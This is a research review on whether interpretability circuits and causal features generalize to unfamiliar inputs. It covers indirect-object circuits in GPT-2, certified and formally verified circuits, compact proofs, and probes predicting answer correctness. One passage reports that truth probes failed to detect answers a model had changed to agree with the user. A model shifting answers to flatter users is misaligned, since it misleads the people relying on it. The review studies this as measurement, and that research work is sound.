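The original prompts look like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". One variant adds "Mary was happy" after the first clause, and another also adds "Mary sat on a bench". The right answer is still "Mary", but the rule that Wang and colleagues proposed now discards both names. Wang and colleagues had tested similar prompts only on the full model, while Nainani and colleagues also ran the isolated circuit, using 200 prompts of each kind. The table gives logit differences, with each circuit's score as a fraction of the full model's in brackets.

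| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 (0.90) | – |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 (1.29) | 1.62 (0.77) |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 (2.59) | 0.97 (0.79) |

A perfectly faithful circuit would have a fraction of 1. On the new prompts, the original circuit performs far better than the model, so it describes the model badly even though its answers are good.

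The cause is the way researchers test a circuit. The original circuit has connections into the Duplicate Token Heads only from the second "John", because the original prompts repeated no other name. To isolate the circuit, the experimenters replace everything that arrives by other connections with an average. The second "Mary" therefore never reaches those heads, and the test in effect gives the circuit the answer by leaving "John" as the only repeated name it can detect. One of the S-Inhibition Heads attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

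Nainani and colleagues then used the original patching method to search for a new circuit on each kind of prompt. They found the same 26 heads and no others. Each extra mention of Mary added 10 connections, raising the total from 110 to 120 and then 130. Through these connections, the S-Inhibition Heads receive information about both repeated names and partly suppress the correct one, which is why the model does worse.

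The model still has to choose between two repeated names. It does better when Mary comes first in the sentence, and one of the Previous Token Heads attends mostly to whichever name came first. The original three-step rule includes nothing like this. Nainani and colleagues leave a fuller study to later work.

They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, whose domain of invariance now includes prompts with one or two more sentences about Mary, but not for the three-step rule or the exact list of connections. The looser description, that certain heads respond to repeated names, extrapolated better than either, because it would lead us to expect both the model's worse performance and the new connections. But all these prompts are short English stories about two people, and even the enlarged circuits miss more than a fifth of the model's score.

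### Simplifying what a component does

A circuit can also fail on new inputs because researchers have simplified what one of its components does. An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position, and attends most where the lists match best. Researchers often reduce these lists to the few directions along which they vary most, so that they can plot them. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) puts the reduced lists back into the network and compares its answers with those of the original network.

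Their first networks had two layers with one head each, and were trained on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The networks had to name the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back. Their accuracy was perfect on new strings with familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, almost perfect on unfamiliar arrangements, and about 75% on deeper nesting.

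The simplified network, which kept only four directions in the second layer's head, agreed with the original on nearly 100% of strings with familiar arrangements. It often disagreed on unfamiliar arrangements, although the original was still almost always right. Anyone who studied the simplified version would have underestimated what the original network had learned.

Friedman and colleagues also made the head attend only to its single best match, and this simplification erred in the opposite direction. It was faithful to the real network everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Reliance on the 1,000 training strings used to find the four directions can't explain both failures, because the second simplification used no data.

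The directions that vary most seem to encode coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and these are often enough for familiar strings. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simpler demonstration with a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the experimenters kept two directions, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four.

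Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in four-layer networks trained on Java functions to complete code one character at a time. Reducing a head's lists changed the networks' predictions more often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket. The worst case was a head that apparently helps to copy words from earlier in the function. With that head simplified, predictions on repeated words matched the original network's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages.

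These simplified descriptions hold for new examples of a familiar kind, which is what an ordinary held-out test covers. Neuroscientists had similar trouble with the retina. Early research used bars and grids as stimuli, and only later work with more natural scenes revealed cells that respond when an object moves differently from its background. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time in small networks, and suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would produce larger errors.

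### Would other examples have given the same circuit?

Before testing whether a circuit holds on new inputs, researchers can check whether slightly different examples would have led them to the same circuit, and often they would not. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that a common method found. In the paper's own example, an ordinary circuit for recognising African crocodiles in photographs included a neuron that responds to birds.

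Their method can be wrapped around any procedure for finding circuits:

1. Start with a set of examples, such as 50 photographs of one kind of object.
2. Delete each example at random with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
3. Run the circuit-finding procedure on the rest and record which components it selects.
4. Do this 1,000 times.
5. Keep a component if the procedure almost certainly selects it in more than 95% of such runs, and leave out all others.

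The random deletions are what make a guarantee possible. Suppose someone swaps one photograph for another. In 60% of runs the deletion would have removed that photograph anyway, so the old and new sets give the same result. The swap can therefore change at most 40% of the votes, and a component that had more than 95% still has more than 55%. With two swaps, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of runs are sure to be unaffected, and the component could lose its majority. In general, with deletion probability p and threshold τ, the majority is safe against r changes as long as:

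pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this allows one change. Adding or removing a photograph also counts as a change. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than with certainty because the 1,000 runs are only a sample.

Anani and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that each component keeps its place in the certified circuit, but their proof shows only that it keeps a majority of the votes. Suppose the procedure selects a component on every sample except those containing one particular photograph. If the photograph isn't in the dataset, the component gets every vote. If someone swaps it in, the component might get only 60%, which is still a majority but falls below the 95% threshold, so the method would leave it out.

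The GPT-2 small experiments started from 100 prompts per task and deleted 95% or 99% of them in each run, which allows between 8 and 59 changes. With 99% deletion, each run uses one prompt on average, so it provides little evidence about what a circuit needs to cover a varied set of prompts.

The certificate covers only small changes to the examples used for discovery. It certifies which components the method would find, but not how the circuit behaves on new kinds of input. Anani and colleagues tested that behavior separately. They found circuits for 100 categories of ordinary photographs in the image classifier ResNet-101, set every channel outside the circuit to zero, and measured accuracy on several other collections.

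| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Objects outside the network's categories | 81% | 93% | 98% |

They take the results as evidence that the certified circuits, which clearly beat the ordinary ones, capture the concept itself. But a circuit that is right on 94% of those photographs cannot explain what its network does with them when the network is right on 7%. The isolated indirect object circuit had the same fault when the prompt contained a second "Mary".

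The scoring is also generous. Each circuit was tested only on the photographs assigned to its own category, so a crocodile circuit that always output "crocodile" would have scored 100%. This is a particular concern for the last row of the table, where the photographs show objects that belong to none of the network's categories. The table also reports each method's best result over all circuit sizes, chosen separately for each collection. Someone who had only ordinary photographs would not know which size to pick.

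The tests on GPT-2 small used longer prompts with distracting clauses, some of which repeat both names. For indirect object identification, the certified circuit was correct on every test prompt, both familiar and new. Its best result needed 12.9% of the network's 32,491 possible connections on the familiar prompts and 48.7% on the new ones. As in Nainani and colleagues' experiment, the familiar prompts gave too low an estimate of how many connections are required.

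To better test the circuits' structure, Anani and colleagues ran the discovery again on the shifted photographs and compared the two results, using the circuit sizes where certification helped accuracy most. Certified circuits generally overlapped more between the two runs than ordinary ones did, though for objects outside the network's categories the overlap varied widely with both methods. The researchers expect certification to extend to larger language models, but leave testing this to future work.

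### A guarantee about an average

Asiaee certifies a circuit's score using confidence intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the score during an experiment. Researchers often stop testing once the score seems good enough. Ordinary intervals assume that the number of tests was fixed beforehand, so stopping early can make a circuit look better than it is.

With 2,000 tests and scores between 0 and 1, a simple 95% confidence interval extends about 0.03 on either side of the average. The simplest version that remains valid when the results are checked constantly extends 0.07. A more refined version also accounts for how little the scores vary, and it extends only about 0.005 for the indirect object task.

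Asiaee applied this to five sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. Each set recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the normal score on average. For the three Name Mover Heads, it took 110 tests to establish that the true average is at least 90%, and 840 to establish that it is at least 95%. For the set of 13 heads, it took 102 and 357 tests, respectively.

The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, giving those tests less weight so that the average still describes the original mixture. In the digit-reading network described earlier, concentrating on these interventions roughly doubled the number of tests needed to certify a simplified version that was already very accurate, but it was more useful for finding failures.

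The guarantee covers only the inputs and interventions that the researchers specify. For the indirect object task, it covers more prompts drawn in the same way, with the same kind of patch. If the way of drawing prompts or the kind of patch changes, the researchers need a new certificate. In the digit network, one simplified version passed the 90% mark after 64 tests with few swaps, but no version did with many swaps.

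An average can also hide failures on individual prompts from the same distribution. If a set of heads recovers 98% of the score on 99 of every 100 prompts and none of it on the other, its average is still 97%. Asiaee says that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but cannot show whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

### Proofs about nearby inputs

A proof can rule out exceptions. In the earlier toy network, the equation for h2 is enough to prove that the circuit y = h1 agrees with the network for every input up to 10. The proof therefore covers the whole neighbourhood from 4 to 6, but only part of the one from 9.5 to 10.5.

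Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate this kind of reasoning for image networks. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same image. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image in a small region around the examples. Their search starts from the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches the full network within that tolerance.

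They compared these circuits with ones the same search found when it checked agreement only on sample images. The table shows how often the sample-based circuits agreed with the network throughout the region.

| Images | Sample-based circuits that agree throughout | Average size, sample-based | Average size, verified | Average time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
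| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet, from earlier verification research | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits agree with the network in 100% of cases, but only because the search rejects any that do not. The failures of the sample-based circuits are more informative, because these circuits passed on the sampled images but disagreed with the network on some nearby input. Adding one to three components usually prevented these failures. But the verifier looks for the worst case, so some failures may involve patterns of tiny changes that real photographs rarely contain.

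Hadad and colleagues also tested whether a circuit holds when the components outside it take any values they could have for images in the region. Circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their average passed this test between 33% and 63% of the time.

These proofs establish a domain of invariance with a definite boundary and no exceptions inside it. But the domain is small. It contains slightly altered copies of particular images and would not include the same object from another angle. The circuits have at most a few dozen components on average, which are single neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. The neighbourhood of a sentence is also less clear than that of an image, because a word, unlike a pixel value, cannot be changed by a small amount.

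If there are only a few possible inputs, a proof can cover them all. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, in which several different circuits match the full network on all four combinations. Any of these circuits is enough to predict the output, as with the earlier network that checks two truth values.

### Proofs about every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a network works to prove how often it is right across all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check the proofs against the networks' true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

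Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and another is 47, the 50 gets about 41 times as much attention. The closest cases are inputs such as 50, 49, 49 and 49, where the 50 gets just over half the attention.

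An explanation like this shortens the proof because it shows which cases are alike. Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this design must answer correctly on the full input if it does so on certain simpler inputs. These contain at most three different numbers, all taken from the original four, so there are far fewer of them to check. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example that the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last.

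| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of attention as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues assume the most damaging values for whatever the explanation leaves out. Mean ablation assumes typical values, so it can give a circuit a good score on familiar prompts without guaranteeing anything about others. The worst-case assumption is safe, but it becomes very pessimistic when several small errors could add up. One of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. In the real network, these errors mostly do no such harm, but nobody has a short explanation of why, and Gross and colleagues expect the same difficulty in other networks.

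Some of the shorter proofs describe attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Among the 151 networks, those that matched this description more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length. This is unusually direct support for the idea that understanding a mechanism can justify claims about untested inputs.

The domain here is every possible input of four numbers, but the guarantee is again an average. With a proof of 95.3% accuracy, the network could still be wrong on up to about 790,000 inputs, so the proof would be little help to users who mostly entered those inputs. Gross and colleagues can adapt the calculation to another stated distribution. They also tried the approach on 604 other networks trained on inputs of different lengths.

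Even GPT-2 small is far larger than any of these networks. Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones may help with larger networks, but the guarantee would then no longer rule out an unlucky combination of errors.

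## Do causal features predict behaviour on shifted inputs better than other signals?

Proofs of this kind are far out of reach for the language models people use. A more modest aim is to predict which of a model's answers to unfamiliar questions are right. Huang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to find out whether features that causally affect an answer predict its correctness better than other signals, such as the model's confidence.

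### Five tasks and ten shifts

The model had to do five things:

- pick out the name that is not repeated in a sentence (the indirect object task, this time with explicit instructions);
- judge whether a price lies between two bounds;
- name the country a city is in;
- answer multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a test set covering 57 subjects;
- follow an instruction to pretend ignorance of the Harry Potter books, when asked which book a passage comes from.

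For each task, Huang and colleagues chose two changes that leave the task the same but make the model do worse. For example, they replaced English names with those of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese, added typos to the price question, and relabelled the exam options from A, B, C, D to Alpha, Bravo, Charlie, Delta. In their example, the model correctly answers "B" to an algebra question but wrongly answers "Delta" after the relabelling.

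They measured each predictor by its AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect predictor has an AUC-ROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. AUC-ROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a high value does not establish which score should separate answers to trust from answers to check.

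### How the predictors work

The simplest predictor is confidence, the probability the model assigned to the tokens it produced. Huang and colleagues averaged this over the first few tokens or over the tokens that state the answer.

Another signal is a correctness probe, which researchers train on a model's activations, labelled by whether the model's answers were right or wrong. They often take the activations from the last token of the prompt, without evidence of what those activations do.

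Huang and colleagues proposed two methods that start from a known mechanism. They call the main one counterfactual simulation. For the indirect object task it works like this:

1. Take a simple causal model from earlier research. Here its one intermediate variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Use distributed alignment search, on prompts the model answers correctly, to find the part of its activations that holds this variable.
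3. Run the model on a new prompt and note its answer. Say it gives the second name.
4. Copy the located part of the activations into runs on old prompts that the model got right. One of these might be the prompt about Mary and John whose answer is "Mary". If the copied part does encode "second", the model should now answer "John".
5. Score the new answer by how consistently the old runs change as predicted.

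Counterfactual simulation can detect interference from outside the circuit, but it can miss an error already present in the located variable. Suppose the earlier toy network, y = h1 − 2·h2, is meant to copy its input, and researchers have located the answer in h1. For an input of 12, h1 is 12 but the output is 8. Copying h1 into the run on 5 gives 12, which differs from the network's own answer of 8, so the method correctly predicts an error even though nobody has examined h2. For an input of −3, h1 and the output are both 0. Copying h1 into the run on 5 also gives 0, so the method wrongly predicts that the network's answer is correct, when it should have been −3.

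The other method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the variable's value, for instance "first" or "second", from the located part. The score is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely value. If this probability is low, the variable is probably not clearly set, and the answer may be wrong. Value probing needs no extra runs, whereas counterfactual simulation needs one for every old prompt.

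### Results on the shifted prompts

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts and beat earlier baselines by 13.84% in average AUC-ROC. Judging by the scores for individual shifts, this appears to be a gain in percentage points, from about 0.72 to 0.86. The table covers seven of the ten shifts, and for confidence it gives the best of four versions.

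| Shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
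| Exam questions: distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

The score of 0.997 for Chinese names is close to perfect, and the model got about one in six of those prompts wrong. On this shift and the currency one, the two tasks whose mechanisms researchers know best, counterfactual simulation beat the best confidence score or non-causal probe by about 0.23. Elsewhere in the table it was ahead by 0.03 to 0.07, except on longer Harry Potter passages, where confidence scores did better. For the exam questions, the causal model covers only how the model picks an option, not the algebra or law involved.

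Confidence was erratic, though. On longer passages, it scored 0.931 using only the answer tokens but 0.626 using the first few tokens. On the reworded question, the order reversed, with 0.491 for the answer tokens and 0.739 for the first few. Someone who had to pick a version in advance could easily have picked the wrong one.

The advantage also depends on the inputs being shifted. On ordinary prompts, the probe at the last token did better than counterfactual simulation for prices (0.955 against 0.907), and confidence did slightly better for exam questions (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues also gave the model two worked examples with cities from a single country before asking about a city elsewhere. When the example cities were in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score matched counterfactual simulation at about 0.93. When they were in Suriname,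 accuracy fell to 72% and confidence did worse, at 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

Counterfactual simulation differs from confidence in both its features and its method. Comparing correctness probes that differ only in where they read the activations isolates the contribution of the features. Averaged over all ten shifts, a probe on the causal variables scored 0.78, one at the last token 0.71, and one on activations outside the located variables 0.68. The first two scored almost the same on exam questions and Harry Potter, because the causal variable there is at the last token. So the features seem to matter, but by less than the headline figure. Value probing, which also reads the causal variables, averaged about 0.75, only a little above confidence.

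### What a correctness score leaves out

Huang and colleagues chose shifts under which the same mechanism would still solve the task. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes prompts where the right answer is unclear or where a different mechanism should take over. A low score also doesn't predict what the model will do instead. On an exam question with four options, the model could give any of the three wrong answers. For a request that might be harmful, the kind of mistake the model makes may matter more than whether it makes one.

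A more basic limit is that the method can score a prompt only after running the model on it. It checks whether the mechanism is at work on that run, so it doesn't need to assume that the circuit extrapolates, and this makes it useful for monitoring a model in use. *Inside-Out* proposes a related use of circuits in image models, to choose between models on unlabelled data and track their performance after release. Neither method predicts behaviour on prompts the model hasn't yet run on. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) separates predictions about the current run from predictions about future runs, such as whether the model would give the same answer again, and places most work with probes in the first group.

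### A replication on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested both of Huang and colleagues' methods on two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. They mainly wanted to know whether one could predict when this verdict was right. The models were poor judges, with accuracy between 57% and 74% when correct and incorrect programs are weighted equally.

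One kind of shift was between programming languages (Python, C++ and Java). The other was between two collections of Python problems, LiveCodeBench's algorithmic puzzles and BigCodeBench's practical tasks. The table gives AUC-ROC for predicting whether the verdict is right.

| Predictor | Qwen, new language | Qwen, puzzles to practical tasks | Qwen, practical tasks to puzzles | gpt-oss, new language |
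|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 | 0.646 |

Only the results in the first column clearly support Huang and colleagues, where value probing beat the best non-causal predictor for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. No method predicted reliably across the two collections, and the causal methods did slightly worse than guessing when moved from puzzles to practical tasks. When Campos and colleagues predicted whether the program itself was correct, the causal methods had no advantage on either model.

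Even the success with Qwen is more limited than it looks. The models wrote several programs for each problem, so a predictor can score well by recognising problems on which the model judges programs unreliably. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the scores of all the trained predictors for Qwen fell to about 0.62 under a change of language.

They also ran a control that Huang and colleagues lacked, training value probes on random parts of the activations of the same size as the part that distributed alignment search had found. For Qwen, probes on the located part scored 0.70 to 0.75 on new languages, while probes on the random parts scored 0.48 to 0.61. The gain therefore comes from which part the probe uses, not from using fewer numbers.

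In layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, however, a value probe on the located part scored only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than the control probe on a random part. Swapping the located part between two programs in those layers still changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time. Predictions were better from layers 11 and 13, where the swap worked only 54% to 64% of the time. In a late layer, the located part may hold little more than the decision to say "Yes" or "No", which looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

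### Predicting from patterns that ablation does not support

Li and colleagues doubt that a feature has to be causal to be a good predictor. Some of their 270 bracket classifiers relied on counting and others on nesting, but the difference showed only on misordered strings such as ")(". Using only a model's attention on strings like those in training, they tried to predict which rule it would follow.

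They looked for heads that track where a string goes wrong. In "())(", the third bracket is a violation because it makes the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. A head counts as hierarchical if its attention at the end of the string cleanly separates violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the misordered strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of the models that rejected most of these strings, 68% had such a head. No one-layer model had one, and none learned the nesting rule.

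Li and colleagues then ablated attention by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. They found two main types of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend to the violations, and the ablation made models with these heads worse at rejecting misordered strings. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the other positions. The ablation made models with these heads better at rejecting misordered strings. So the presence of a sign-matching head is good evidence that a model follows the nesting rule, even though the head makes the model follow the rule less well.

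The contrast is weaker than it appears because it depends on sorting the heads by how they behave on the misordered strings. To predict behaviour in advance, researchers can sort them only by their behaviour on familiar strings, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads behave differently on the misordered ones. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads this way, ablation tended to make models with either type of head worse at rejecting misordered strings, as a simple causal account would suggest.

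Li and colleagues found a cleaner separation between prediction and causation in 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the grammar moves "does" to the front, while a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The training sentences fit both rules. Heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on those sentences predicted which models would follow the grammar, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. Ablating the heads changed the models' behaviour on the new sentences by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues warn that a null result like this is weak evidence, since other parts of the model may compensate. They call the separation "a proof of existence", not a general rule.

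*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) had already given reason to be careful with attention. It describes transformers trained on bracket sequences whose tidy attention patterns suggest the wrong mechanism, because information can bypass attention altogether. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know how the network works, but it need not be one for Li and colleagues, because a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. Geneticists, for example, can use the link between red hair and a different response to painkillers without supposing that the hair causes the response.

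### Does causal role explain the success?

Li and colleagues' heads resemble Woodward's barometer. Training might produce both the heads and the nesting rule, in which case finding a head would be a reason to expect the rule, but adding one would not produce it. Huang and colleagues instead predict which of a single model's answers are right. They argue that only features the model uses can reliably indicate what it will do. Li and colleagues' results count against this as a general principle, but not against the finding that causal features usually did better in Llama.

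Huang and colleagues' own data show that a feature's causal effect on the answer isn't enough for it to predict correctness under a shift. Features in some early layers had strong effects but predicted poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Features in the late layers of gpt-oss have the same weakness, probably for a different reason. A feature can predict errors only if it differs between right and wrong answers, and an intervention that changes the answer doesn't test for that.

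Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that the direction that predicted truth most widely was less effective at steering a model towards correct answers than narrower directions. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true statements from false ones in five areas, such as logic, fiction and ethics. A probe from one area worked well in the others, but was near chance (about 0.55) at detecting answers that the model had changed to agree with the user. Training on all the areas together gave a direction that worked everywhere. But pushing the activations along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while directions specific to one area strengthened it. So the feature that predicted most widely seems to have played little part in producing true answers.

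Another of Li and colleagues' comparisons suggests what might matter more than causal role. They fitted three predictors to some of the bracket models. One used the hierarchical heads, one used general statistics about attention, and one used only the training settings (the number of layers, the number of heads, and the weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights). They then tested each predictor on other models, chosen either at random or because they had a combination of layers and weight decay that the predictor had never seen.

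| Predictor | AUC-ROC, random models | AUC-ROC, unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The number of layers and the weight decay cause a model to learn one rule or the other, since the experimenters set them and compared the results. They were also the best predictors for familiar combinations of settings, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on new ones. Their effects depend on each other, because weight decay favours nesting in two-layer models but counting in models with one or three layers. The simple formula that Li and colleagues fitted to the settings could not represent this. In Woodward's terms, the causal relationship is unstable because it changes with the background conditions. The attention patterns may have no causal effect, but their connection with the nesting rule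 was more stable between familiar and new combinations.

Testing causal effects is still a good way to narrow the search, since a network has a huge number of features that fit the familiar data. Researchers then need other evidence that the connection between the feature and a right answer survives the shift. Campos and colleagues conclude that a located feature needs checking on held-out data, because its success under intervention did not show whether it would be useful. For a new programming language, that means running at least some programs written in it.
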